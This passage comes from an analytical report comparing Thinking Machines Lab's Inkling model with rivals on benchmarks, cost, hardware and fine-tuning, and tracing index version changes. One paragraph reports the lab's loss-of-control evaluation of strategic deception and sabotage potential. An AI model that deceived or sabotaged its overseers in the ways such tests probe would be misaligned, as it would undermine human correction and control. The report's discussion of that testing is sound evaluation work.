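| Inkling-Small | 917 | July 30 |
| Inkling | 839 | July 30 |

GLM-5.2's rating of about 1266 is inferred from two gaps reported by Artificial Analysis, which put GLM-5.2 about 90 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax-M3 240 points behind Opus. GLM-5.2's lead over Inkling is therefore even larger than on GDPval-AA, though the June and July ratings may not be perfectly comparable.

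Inkling met 19.3% of the rubric's criteria, according to Artificial Analysis' *How Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling performs on agentic knowledge work* (2026). MiMo-V2.5-Pro met 21.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 18.7%. The index ranks the three in the same order, with similarly small gaps. The test is hard for every model. At the June launch, Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, and on 31 of the 91 tasks no model met more than half the criteria.

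The clearest departure from the index's ranking is Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Artificial Analysis placed above Inkling on AA-Briefcase, although Inkling leads it on the index and on GDPval-AA. AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA are both office tests run in the same harness, so Inkling's lead on fairly short tasks doesn't seem to carry over to long projects with many files. Someone choosing a US open-weight model for such projects should probably try Nemotron first.

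#### Presentation and substance

Inkling's rating was higher for presentation (863) than for analysis (764). If the two scales are comparable, this fits the idea that Inkling's work looks better than its reasoning deserves. Its analysis rating was far below those of the leaders, Claude Fable 5 (1764) and Kimi K3 (1760), which Artificial Analysis reported five days earlier. A gap of 1,000 points implies that graders would prefer Inkling's analysis to Claude Fable 5's about three times in 1,000. The exact rate is unreliable at so large a gap, but graders would clearly favor Claude Fable 5.

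Inkling-Small's combined rating was 78 points higher than Inkling's, a gap that would correspond to winning 61% of comparisons if the rating came from head-to-head judgments alone. Yet it met 20% of the criteria to Inkling's 19%, and Artificial Analysis attributes much of its lead to better presentation. The margins of error on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a later edition of the test, are around 10 points either way for the leading models. If July's margins were similar, the lead isn't due to chance. But anyone who mainly needs correct work has little reason on this evidence to prefer either model, except that Inkling-Small is cheaper to run.

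Inkling-Small also finished in 34 turns per task on average, against Inkling's 81. Inkling's median was only 49 turns, so a minority of very long runs raised its average, and the longer half of its runs must have averaged at least 113 turns. Inkling made about one tool call for every two turns, so in at least half of its turns it opened no file, ran no code and wrote nothing to disk. It may have been planning or stuck in those turns. Artificial Analysis found no strong link between turns and performance across models, so the turn count alone doesn't explain the low rating. Still, Inkling met no more of the criteria despite taking more turns.

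Checking the finished product might help. The models with the best presentation looked at images of their own output far more often than weaker ones. Claude Fable 5 did so 21 times per task and Claude Opus 4.8 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. Inkling can read images, so its design allows such checks. Its rubric results were worst, however, on files other than spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and Word documents. If that group includes the design mock-ups, the result contrasts with Inkling's good showing on Design Arena. This may be because a mock-up in AA-Briefcase has to meet requirements scattered across old emails and meeting notes, while a web app on Design Arena only has to satisfy the person looking at it.

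### Sessions with real users

Arena also ranks models as agents on real work that people give them. Its Agent Arena leaderboard draws on signals such as file downloads, expressions of disapproval and repeated attempts, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). By August 13 it covered 49 models and almost 1.8 million sessions (Arena, 2026). Because users bring their own tasks, the leaderboard reflects what people actually ask for, but it controls difficulty less than a fixed test does.

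In a post on July 20, Arena (2026) placed Inkling 30th overall and ninth among open-weight models, with these results:

| Signal | Inkling's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from command-line errors | +6.4% | 18 |
| Confirmed task success | −5.6% | 29 |
| Tool hallucination | −0.9% | 35 |
| Steerability | −10.4% | 35 |
| Praise versus complaint | −18.0% | 38 |

The post lists Inkling's overall score as +9.6%, which is almost certainly a mistake, since the five signals average −5.7%. A score of +9.6% would also have put Inkling close to Claude Opus 4.8, which was among the leaders with +9.78% in August. On August 18, Arena ranked Inkling eleventh among open-weight models, with −6.8%, and Inkling-Small twelfth, with −7.0%. The average task cost $0.20 with Inkling and $0.09 with Inkling-Small.

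These results agree with the index in two ways. Arena named Thinking Machines Lab the top US lab for open agentic AI, on a leaderboard that had included Nemotron 3 Ultra since June. The 0.2-point difference between Inkling and Inkling-Small is also consistent with the one-point difference on the index. Among all open-weight models, Inkling ranks slightly lower on Arena than on the index, where it was sixth at release and eighth at the end of July, but Arena covers a different set of models.

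Inkling's worst figure is for praise and complaints, the signal closest to users' direct opinion. On Design Arena, by contrast, people liked its finished apps about as much as GLM-5.2's. Design Arena voters see only the finished app, not the mistakes and delays that people see when they work with an agent.

Inkling's best signal, command-line recovery, deserves less trust. Arena replaced the measure in October because it counted only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so a model that made no errors earned no credit. The old rules also misjudged some calls, such as by treating an empty search result as a failure. Arena had revised its steerability measure in September because the earlier version rewarded a model for fixing a mistake after a user's correction, but not for avoiding the mistake. Inkling's low steerability score may therefore understate or overstate how well it follows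 instructions before any correction.

### How far ahead GLM-5.2 is on another index

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's aggregate of many benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scores 152.7, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.7. The size of GLM-5.2's lead is open to question, because these scores are close and its confidence interval (149.0 to 159.7) overlaps almost completely with Kimi K2.6's (148.6 to 158.0).

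Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI use different scales, but Claude Fable 5, which scores 161.0 on Epoch AI's index, gives a common reference point. GLM-5.2's score is 47% of the way from Kimi K2.6's to Claude Fable 5's on the Artificial Analysis index, but only 14% of the way on Epoch AI's. Kimi K2.6 is close to Inkling on the Artificial Analysis index, so GLM-5.2's large lead over models of that level probably depends a good deal on which tests an index includes.

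## The lab's statement that Inkling was not the strongest model

In its launch post, Thinking Machines Lab wrote that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed." The lab recommended it as a base for customization because its reasoning is efficient, it accepts several kinds of input, and it can be fine-tuned on the lab's Tinker service. Inkling used far fewer tokens than GLM-5.2, but MiniMax-M3 and the lab's own Inkling-Small used no more than Inkling did. Fine-tuning can turn a middling open-weight model into a very good specialist, although the best-measured examples started from other companies' models.

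### How people took the statement

The statement was accurate and, if anything, mild, since Inkling ranked sixth among open-weight models on the index.

The model card is more explicit about abilities that bear on loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. To assess this risk, Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling's agentic capability, strategic deception and potential for sabotage. It found the model "materially below frontier capabilities", which is reassuring for safety. The lab gave no scores, but the finding fits Inkling's poor results on long office projects. The finding applies to the model as released, though, and a customer who fine-tunes Inkling for agentic work is trying to improve one of the abilities the lab tested.

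Reporters mostly took the admission to reflect the lab's choice of market. Axios described a bet that companies care less about having the smartest general model than about having one they can customize. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) put the admission in its headline. *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that the lab did not aim to make money from Inkling itself. The lab's revenue came from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. The admission therefore did less harm to Thinking Machines than it would do to a company that sells access to its best model.

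Latent Space (2026) collected researchers' reactions from launch day. Several thought the restrained wording made the lab more credible. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, called Inkling the new best American model but placed it a bit behind GLM-5.2 on agentic tests and behind Kimi K2.6 on multimodal tasks, which involve more than text. The commentator Scaling01 found the benchmarks "not that great" and suspected the lab of rushing the release to get ahead of Kimi K3, though nothing in the launch materials supports this. Another, TeortaxesTex, suggested that middling scores might mean the lab had taken fewer shortcuts. That is possible, but readers can't tell from a leaderboard whether a model scored lower because its makers hadn't tuned it to the tests or because it was weaker.

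Willison welcomed a new US contender but noted that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US labs. The lab was more open about Inkling's rank than about its training data.

### Tokens and computation

Artificial Analysis supported the efficiency claim with token counts. Inkling averaged 25,000 output tokens per index task, compared with 43,000 for GLM-5.2, 38,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 37,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison left out MiniMax-M3, which scored three points higher than Inkling and which Artificial Analysis had measured a month earlier at 24,000 tokens per task.

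GLM-5.1 was about level with Inkling in both score and tokens used per task. Its successor, GLM-5.2, scored 11 points higher but used 65% more tokens per task. Some of GLM-5.2's lead over Inkling may therefore come from longer thinking, which also makes the model slower and more expensive to use.

Token counts also hide how much work each token takes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) estimates that work with a simple rule:

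output computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × output tokens

The rule multiplies by 2 because each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. For Inkling, this gives 2 × 41 billion active parameters × 25,000 tokens, or about 2,050 trillion operations per index task. The table applies the rule to the token counts from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Active parameters | Trillion operations per task |
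|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 43,000 | 40 billion | 3,440 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 | 24,000 | 23 billion | 1,100 |
| Inkling | 41 | 25,000 | 41 billion | 2,050 |
| GLM-5.1 | about 40 | 26,000 | 40 billion | 2,080 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, before its update | 40 | 45,000 | 13 billion | 1,170 |
| Inkling-Small | 40 | 24,000 | 12 billion | 580 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote almost twice as many tokens as Inkling but needed a little over half the computation, because each of its tokens takes much less computation to produce. MiniMax-M3 also needed about half as much as Inkling, and Inkling-Small a bit more than a quarter. The ratios are rough because the rule ignores the computation used to read the input, which can be large in agentic tests. Still, Inkling looks efficient mainly when compared with GLM-5.2.

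Inkling's token efficiency relative to other models varies by test. It is most impressive on the banking test, where Inkling scored 23.7% with 8,400 tokens per task, according to the lab, while GLM-5.2 scored 26.8% with 19,500. MiniMax-M3 used only 5,000 tokens there but scored just 13%. On GDPval-AA v2, the office-work test, MiniMax-M3 used 43,100 tokens to Inkling's 28,600 but did much better work. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored slightly higher than Inkling with 22,800.

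The lab's claim is weakest on long office projects. On AA-Briefcase, Inkling used 52,200 tokens per task. Nemotron 3 Ultra used 47,500 and was rated higher than Inkling, while Inkling-Small used 29,000 and was rated higher than both.

### What lower effort costs

Users set Inkling's effort as a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Thinking effort* lists the named levels as none (0), minimal (0.01), low (0.3), medium (0.6), high (0.9) and xhigh (0.99). The software turns the number into a short message that the model reads before the conversation starts.

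Inkling learned to respond to this message during training. According to Raschka, the lab applied a penalty to every token, which pushed the model toward shorter or longer answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right answer earns a reward of 1 and every thousand tokens subtract 0.01. Thinking for another 10,000 tokens then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. With a tenth of that penalty, the threshold falls to one point.

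The effort setting influences the model's behavior but doesn't determine it. Effort 0 discourages reasoning but doesn't prevent it, and the lab warns that higher values don't guarantee longer or better answers. In Hugging Face's small informal trial, Inkling used 233 tokens at medium effort to count objects described in a recording, but only 161 at the highest effort.

The July score of 41 most likely reflects xhigh effort, because the lab listed several of Artificial Analysis's results in a column headed 0.99. The default effort is high, so someone who left the setting alone would probably have used a slightly weaker and much cheaper model than the one in the ranking.

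Artificial Analysis later tested both levels on version 5.0.2 of the index. Scores from that version can be compared with each other but not with the score of 41. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*, except for the token totals, which come from its separate pages for Inkling and Inkling-Small.

| Model and effort | Score on version 5.0.2 | Output tokens, whole index | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
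|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, xhigh | 13 | 80.3 million | $1.35 | 9.7 |
| Inkling, high | 11 | 38.3 million | $0.62 | 4.2 |
| Inkling-Small, upper setting | 13 | 71.6 million | $0.20 | 3.8 |
| Inkling-Small, high | 10 | 31.0 million | $0.06 | 1.7 |

Lowering Inkling's effort from xhigh to high cut its tokens and cost by more than half and its score by about two points (or one, according to another of the firm's pages, which lists xhigh at 12). That is a good trade for many uses, and the lab deserves credit for making it easy. But Inkling-Small at its upper setting scored higher than Inkling at high effort for a third of the cost, so changing models was a better first step for saving money than lowering the effort.

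Thinking Machines Lab's own tests support its statement. Inkling-Small scored higher than Inkling on Humanity's Last Exam at every thinking budget. Inkling's best efficiency result is on Terminal-Bench, where it matched Nemotron 3 Ultra's score with about a third of the tokens. Raschka calls this result useful, but adds that a fair speed comparison would need the same hardware, number format and batch size for both models.

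### What Inkling cost in July

Inkling was slightly more expensive per token than GLM-5.2. These were the launch prices on the models' own services, per million tokens:

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, 64K context | $1.87 | $0.374 | $4.68 |
| Inkling, 256K context | $3.74 | $0.748 | $9.36 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 |

Cached input is text that the service processed in an earlier request, such as the opening of a long conversation. Agents resend their history at every step, so the price of cached input matters a lot for agentic work. Inkling's price was 44% higher than GLM-5.2's, even at the short-context rate.

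Artificial Analysis did not include a cost per index task in its July article on Inkling, but its June figures for other models allow an estimate. Inkling's output alone would cost

25,000 × $4.68 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.12

The cost of input is harder to estimate. GLM-5.1 cost $0.25 per task, including about $0.11 for output, which leaves about $0.14 for input. GLM-5.2 cost $0.46 per task, and the same calculation gives $0.27 for input. If Inkling used as many input tokens as one of these models, its higher input prices would put its total between about $0.30 and $0.50 per task. Long inputs would raise that total, and it would double if the 256K rate applied to every task.

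Kimi K2.6 cost $0.31 per task, MiniMax-M3 $0.18 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.05. Inkling was therefore probably no cheaper than Kimi and almost certainly more expensive than the other two, which both scored higher. It could have been cheaper than MiniMax-M3 only if its input had cost less than about six cents per task, under half of what GLM-5.1's input cost. Inkling's shorter answers saved about seven cents of output per task compared with GLM-5.2, but its input prices could easily have cancelled that saving.

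Prices fell later. Doubleword offered a compressed version of Inkling for $1.20 per million input tokens and $4.00 per million output tokens. By November, the lab's own prices were $1.00 and $4.05, while Inkling-Small cost $0.30 and $1.20.

### Hardware and access

Anyone who runs Inkling on their own machines has to pay for enough memory to hold it, regardless of the model's token count. Even compressed to 600 gigabytes, Inkling needs four of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight H200s, the same hardware that Inkling-Small needs at full precision. Compressed, Inkling-Small fits in 180 gigabytes and can run on a single B300.

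The software company Unsloth compressed Inkling to 270 gigabytes by storing most weights in about one bit each. The compressed version keeps only about 74% of the original's top-1 accuracy, which probably measures how often it chooses the same next token as the original. A user short of memory would likely do better with a compressed Inkling-Small, which is even smaller and loses much less in compression.

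Self-hosting on rented hardware suits only busy services, unless privacy or control is worth the extra cost. Hugging Face quotes $22 an hour for a setup that runs compressed Inkling-Small at 140 tokens per second for one user. At that speed, a million tokens take about two hours and cost about $44, compared with the lab's later price of $1.20. Many people would have to share the machine to match that price.

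Inkling's ability to accept text, images and audio is the easiest part of the lab's case to confirm. GLM-5.2 takes only text, and Hugging Face describes Inkling as the first open model of around a trillion parameters to take all three. However, Kimi K2.6 was better with images, and audio was at first hard to use through hosted services. Hugging Face was still adding audio support at launch. Cloudflare lists the lab's own beta service in its catalog, but notes that the connection it uses has no audio input and is better suited to low-traffic testing than to full production.

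Outside demand may also have been limited. Doubleword stopped serving Inkling on October 30 and now points customers to Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model Inkling had overtaken in July. One host's decision is weak evidence, and other providers still offered Inkling in November.

### Measured results from fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab's strongest evidence for customization predates Inkling. In June 2026, the lab published *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a study by Bridgewater's AI group on six routine tasks from an investor's day. These included deciding whether a news article mattered to a senior investor and finding where the boilerplate in an email began.

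Leading closed models averaged about 50% accuracy with a plain description of each task. Instructions written by experts raised their accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on examples that investors had checked. Its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 84.7%, and it cost 13.8 times less to run per task than the closed models.

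Much of the effort went into the training examples. Labels from outside contractors were unreliable, but having investors check every document would have been expensive. The team trained a model on the flawed labels and ran it over the same documents. Investors then checked only the documents where the model's answer differed from the label, since either the label was wrong or the case was hard.

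The training method mattered as much. The team tested it by removing one part at a time. Accuracy fell to 72.2% when training did not alternate between the six tasks from batch to batch, and to 74.6% without the team's preferred training objective. Either change would have left the fine-tuned model below the best closed model.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison isn't independent, since both companies have an interest in the result. The answers counted as correct were Bridgewater's own judgments, which the closed models could learn about only through a prompt. But any company with private expertise would be in the same situation, so the test is fair to the question a customer would ask. A gain of 40 percentage points is also far too large for a favorable setup to explain.

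The study is better evidence for Tinker than for Inkling. Anaconda's *A hedge fund beat every frontier model it tested* notes that none of the steps depend on the choice of base model. Tinker also works with models other than Inkling. When the lab opened the service to everyone, customers could already fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*.

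A product made with Tinker also shows that a base model's general rank may matter little for a narrow job. Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b into a search agent called Context-1. Even the larger gpt-oss-120b scored only 24 on the index in July, but Chroma reports that Context-1 finds evidence about as well as leading models do, and up to ten times faster. This is a customer's own account, relayed on the website of Thinking Machines Lab, which sells Tinker.

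There is less evidence for Inkling itself. Bespoke Labs' *Personalizing Inkling for your Code Repository with Post-Training* describes training Inkling to work on fontTools, a Python font library. The company first trained it to imitate a stronger model's solutions, then used reinforcement learning. The company reports a "significant lift" on tasks held back from training and good general performance on other benchmarks. Hugging Face published a worked example in which Inkling also learned to predict how its software environment would respond to its actions.

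In the lab's demonstration, Inkling was asked to fine-tune itself so that it never used the letter "e". It wrote the test, generated the training data, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. This is an appealing example of agentic work, but one successful run of a word game doesn't show how much a business would gain.

Fine-tuning may also interfere with the effort setting. In its documentation, the lab told customers to choose one effort level and use it both to generate and to process the training examples. Guidance on training across several levels was still to come. A customer who did this would know how the new model behaves at that level, but would need to test whether the other levels still worked as before.

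### Whether a stronger base model would gain as much

The index can't settle the lab's claim because Artificial Analysis tests each model as released, before any further fine-tuning. A direct test would fine-tune several base models on the same examples with the same training budget, then compare them on new tasks from several fields. At launch, mtslive noted in *Thinky's Twinky Inkling* that no such benchmarks existed yet and saw "a strong case for starting with GLM 5.2" when building a custom model for internal work.

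That seems right for coding and other text-based agentic work. GLM-5.2's weights are public under the MIT license, so its users can fine-tune it too. Inkling starts behind GLM-5.2, by 23 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, and would end up ahead only if it gained enough more from fine-tuning to overcome the gap.

A stronger model may even learn faster. In the kind of reinforcement learning the Bridgewater team used, the model tries each problem several times, and training compares each attempt with the average of the group:

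advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

If every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. On CritPt, the physics test, Inkling's success rate was 5% and GLM-5.2's was 21%. If every problem were equally hard, Inkling would succeed at least once in a group of eight attempts 34% of the time, and GLM-5.2 would 85% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, which narrows the difference, and showing the model good solutions first can narrow it further, but GLM-5.2 would still start ahead.

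The argument is weaker for narrow tasks such as Bridgewater's, where training on good examples raised a model's score from below 50% to well above every rival's. When training adds 40 points, a modest difference at the start may disappear. Inkling also has advantages that are harder to add later. It knows more facts than GLM-5.2, judging by AA-Omniscience, and it already handles images and audio. However, mtslive reports that a researcher at the hosting company Baseten used further training to give GLM-5.2 some ability to process images.

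For a customer who wants a US model, Inkling-Small is probably the more serious rival. In part of its training, an early version wrote answers and Inkling, as its teacher, scored them. The lab then continued reinforcement learning on coding tasks for two weeks, and Inkling-Small scored higher than Inkling on reasoning and coding benchmarks, though not on factual knowledge. This result is good evidence that further training can improve a model in this family. Inkling is still the better starting point mainly for work that depends on broad knowledge or for tasks like the banking test, where Inkling-Small did much worse.

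## Inkling's score on later versions of the index

Inkling's score fell from 41 in July 2026 to 12 in November because Artificial Analysis had replaced almost all of the tests. The model had not changed. About 24 of the 41 points came from tests the firm later dropped, and another 13 from tests it replaced with harder versions. On the new tests, GLM-5.2 stayed ahead of Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra drew about level with it. In October, a newer Nvidia model replaced Inkling as the leading US open-weight model.

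| Version | In use from | Inkling's score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 16 | 41 | – |
| 4.1.1 | August 6 | 42 | New AI graders, updated banking test |
| 4.2 | September 4 | about 32 (estimate) | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added, GPQA dropped |
| 4.3 | September | 26 | Harder Terminal-Bench, banking test replaced |
| 4.3.2 | September | 25 | New method of fitting Elo ratings |
| 5.0 | Late October | – | Three new tests, four old ones dropped |
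| 5.0.1 | November | 12 | CritPt regraded |
| 5.0.2 | About the end of November | 13 | Terminal-Bench updated again |

The score of 42 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Inkling (xhigh) vs. Nex-N2-Pro*, which doesn't name an index version, but the score fits the small rise in August. The score of 26 comes from the firm's *Inkling (xhigh) 与 Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) 对比*. The firm's *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)* gives 25 and lists an edition of AA-Briefcase that arrived with version 4.3.2. The score of 12 is on the firm's page for Thinking Machines Lab's model. The estimate for version 4.2 applies that version's weights to Inkling's known results.

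### What each version changed

Version 4.1.1 raised scores slightly. Besides introducing the new graders, it corrected the banking test, whose earlier grader had made mistakes when a model ran into trouble and then recovered. GLM-5.2's banking score was 27% in June and is now 34.6%, a gain that would add about one point to its index score at the test's weight in version 4.1.

Version 4.2 was the first large change. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it released parts of version 5 early, as version 4.2, because the best models were improving so quickly. The firm dropped GPQA because the leading models had become too good at it to tell apart. It added AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, at 15% of the weight, and GDP.pdf at 10%. It cut the banking test from 14% to 5%, GDPval-AA from 20% to 10% and Terminal-Bench from 16% to 10%. It also roughly doubled the weight of private test material,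 to 40%, to make it harder for labs to tune their models to the tests.

GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents. The tasks have 1,275 grading criteria, or about 13 each, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of them, so even fairly good answers can score low. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 25% of the tasks (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). At 80%, it would pass about 5.5%. Inkling passed 13%, which on the same assumption corresponds to meeting about 85% of the criteria. The criteria for a task are surely not independent, so the real share could be much lower.

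Inkling's score fell by roughly ten points when the index moved to version 4.2. Removing GPQA lowered it by 5.2 points, and the lower weights for GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and banking accounted for most of the rest. The two new tests added only 3.8 points, although they made up a quarter of the index.

Artificial Analysis followed with version 4.3 within the month, replacing two of the index's tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 66 harder tasks and a different harness, replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1. AutomationBench-AA, with 657 private tasks from the software company Zapier, replaced the banking test. In AutomationBench-AA, a model works across simulated business programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It earns partial credit for each objective it completes, but breaking a single rule reduces the task's score to zero.

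The new edition of Terminal-Bench alone lowered Inkling's index score by about 5.4 points. Inkling had completed 55% of the old tasks but completed only about 1% of the new ones, or one or two successes in 198 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best model on the new edition, completed 59.1%.

The firm then changed how it turns judges' verdicts into Elo ratings. The new method, called Crowd-BT, allows for judges who sometimes pick the weaker submission. In its usual form, if E_A is the share of comparisons that model A deserves to win and q is the judge's reliability, then

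chance that the judge picks A = q × E_A + (1 − q) × (1 − E_A)

With E_A = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the judge picks A 74% of the time. The older method would have used 74% as A's true strength, which would have made A's lead too small. According to Artificial Analysis, the change shifted the AA-Briefcase ratings but left the order of the models mostly unchanged.

Version 5.0 removed GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and the original Humanity's Last Exam. It halved the weight of GDP.pdf and weighted knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each. The new coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 tasks that each require a change to an open-source project, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from scientific research. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis also replaced CritPt with the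 40 hardest problems from a revised edition of that test. The only change in version 5.0.1 was better grading of those physics problems.

### Where the 41 points went

Of the July tests, only AA-Omniscience is still in the index in nearly its old form, now with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000.

| Test in July | Inkling's points | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 7.4 | Dropped in 5.0 |
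| GPQA | 5.2 | Dropped in 4.2 |
| AA-LCR | about 4.1 | Dropped in 5.0 |
| SciCode | 3.7 | Dropped in 5.0 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 3.3 | Dropped in 4.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 8.8 | Harder edition from 4.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.6 | HLE-Diamond from 5.0 |
| CritPt | 0.3 | Hard subset of a new edition from 5.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, both components | 4.7 | Updated in 5.0 |

The first five rows add up to 23.7 points and the next three to 12.7. Inkling scored especially well on GPQA and AA-LCR, which together made up 12% of the July index but nearly a quarter of Inkling's points. Most strong models scored well on them, so dropping them lowered every model's score.

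Inkling's results changed little on the tests that the firm initially kept. Between July and version 4.3, its score rose from 46% to 47% on SciCode and from 30% to 32% on Humanity's Last Exam, and stayed at 5% on CritPt. Its GDPval-AA rating fell from 1238 to 1165, but the firm had re-anchored that scale in between. Other models that were already out in July also lost points on the index. Claude Fable 5 fell from 60 on version 4.1 to 50 on version 4.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 59 to 47.

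But Inkling lost more than those two. Its deficit to Claude Fable 5 grew from 19 points to 24, so the harder tests showed a larger gap between Inkling and the best closed models than the July index had. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, one point ahead of Inkling in July, fell to 26 as well.

The newer tasks also take more work, so Inkling's cost per task rose from $0.61 on version 4.3 to $1.35 on version 5.0.1, even though prices per token did not change.

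### Inkling and its July rivals on version 5

GLM-5.2 has no total on version 5 because its results cover only seven of the ten components, but those seven are enough to put it ahead of Inkling. The table applies the version 5 weights to the results in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2* and compares them with Inkling-Small's results at high effort, which Artificial Analysis lists for all ten components.

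| Component | Weight | Inkling-Small's result | Points | GLM-5.2's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15 | 770 | 2.03 | 1225 | 5.44 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15 | 1.5% | 0.23 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15 | 0.0% | 0.00 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10 | 9.5% | 0.95 | – | – |
| HLE-Diamond | 10 | 8.4% | 0.84 | 17.7% | 1.77 |
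| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 10 | 30.5% | 3.05 | 21.1% | 2.11 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 5 | 36.7% | 1.84 | 74.1% | 3.71 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5 | 4.1% | 0.21 | 28.4% | 1.42 |
| GDP.pdf | 5 | 8.0% | 0.40 | 10.4% | 0.52 |
| **Total** | 100 | | **9.6** | | **15.1 or more** |

Inkling-Small's components add up to its published score of 10. AA-Omniscience contributes half of that score, while the four coding and science tests contribute only 1.2 points despite carrying half the index's weight.

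Inkling probably has a similar profile. Its version 4.3 results on AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench, together with its July results on AA-Omniscience, would give it about 9.4 points under the version 5 weights. Its total of 12 then leaves two or three points for FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt and HLE-Diamond combined.

GLM-5.2 therefore leads Inkling by at least two or three points on version 5, and by more if it scored any points on the three missing tests. If it scored the same on the new CritPt as on the old one, its total would be about 17. On version 4.3.2, the same kind of calculation gives GLM-5.2 about 34, nine points more than Inkling.

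The gap between Inkling and GLM-5.2 looks smaller on version 5 mainly because of Terminal-Bench. GLM-5.2's lead on that test added 3.7 points to the gap in July, but it now adds nothing because both models complete about 1% of the tasks. The test has become too hard for both models, and Inkling hasn't caught up at terminal work. Most of the remaining gap comes from AA-Briefcase (2.9 points) and AutomationBench-AA (1.2 points). Both use private tasks, so it is hard to attribute GLM-5.2's lead over Inkling to leaked questions.

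Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 12 on version 5, the same as Inkling, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*. Inkling had led by three points both in July and on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists Nemotron's version 4.3 score as 23.

| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Inkling's lead on version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
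| GDP.pdf | 13% | 5% | 0.8 |
| SciCode | 47% | 40% | 0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 28% | 0.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1165 | 1091 | 0.4 |
| CritPt | 5% | 3% | 0.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 3% | 0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 1% | 1% | 0.0 |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | 77% | 79% | −0.1 |
| AA-Briefcase | 836 | 878 | −0.3 |

Version 5 dropped or replaced most of the tests that had put Inkling ahead, and halved the weight of GDP.pdf. The tests that carried over give Inkling a lead of only about 0.3 points. Its advantage on GDP.pdf may come partly from its ability to read images, since Artificial Analysis sends page images to models that can read them and only the extracted text to others, including Nemotron.

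It is harder to tell whether Kimi K2.6 would still rank above Inkling. Its two-point lead in July came partly from Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode and GPQA. Those advantages no longer count, but neither do Inkling's in GDPval-AA and the banking test. The index still counts Kimi's lower hallucination rate and Inkling's better factual knowledge. On the July rates, those two components together would put Kimi half a point ahead under the new weights, which is too little to settle the order.

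#### The median of 23

Within weeks, Inkling fell from above average to near the bottom among open-weight models of more than 150 billion parameters. It scored 25 on version 4.3.2, where the median for these models was 19, and 12 on version 5.0.1, where the median was 23.

The median rose even though the tests got harder, which suggests that the group of models changed. Raschka found version 5.0 totals on November 2 for only 15 of the 87 models that his gallery had matched to pages at Artificial Analysis. The firm seems to have tested mostly recent models on the new version, so many of the older, weaker models that Inkling used to beat are no longer in the comparison. Inkling is weak beside the current generation, but the median of 23 doesn't mean that half of all large open-weight models score almost twice as high.

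Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, gives an idea of what a model near that median does better. Raschka lists the model's total score as 26 and breaks it down by category. The same calculation works for Inkling-Small.

| Category | Mistral Large 4 | Inkling-Small, high effort | Difference in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 40.6 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Coding | 18.9 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
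| Science | 13.0 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
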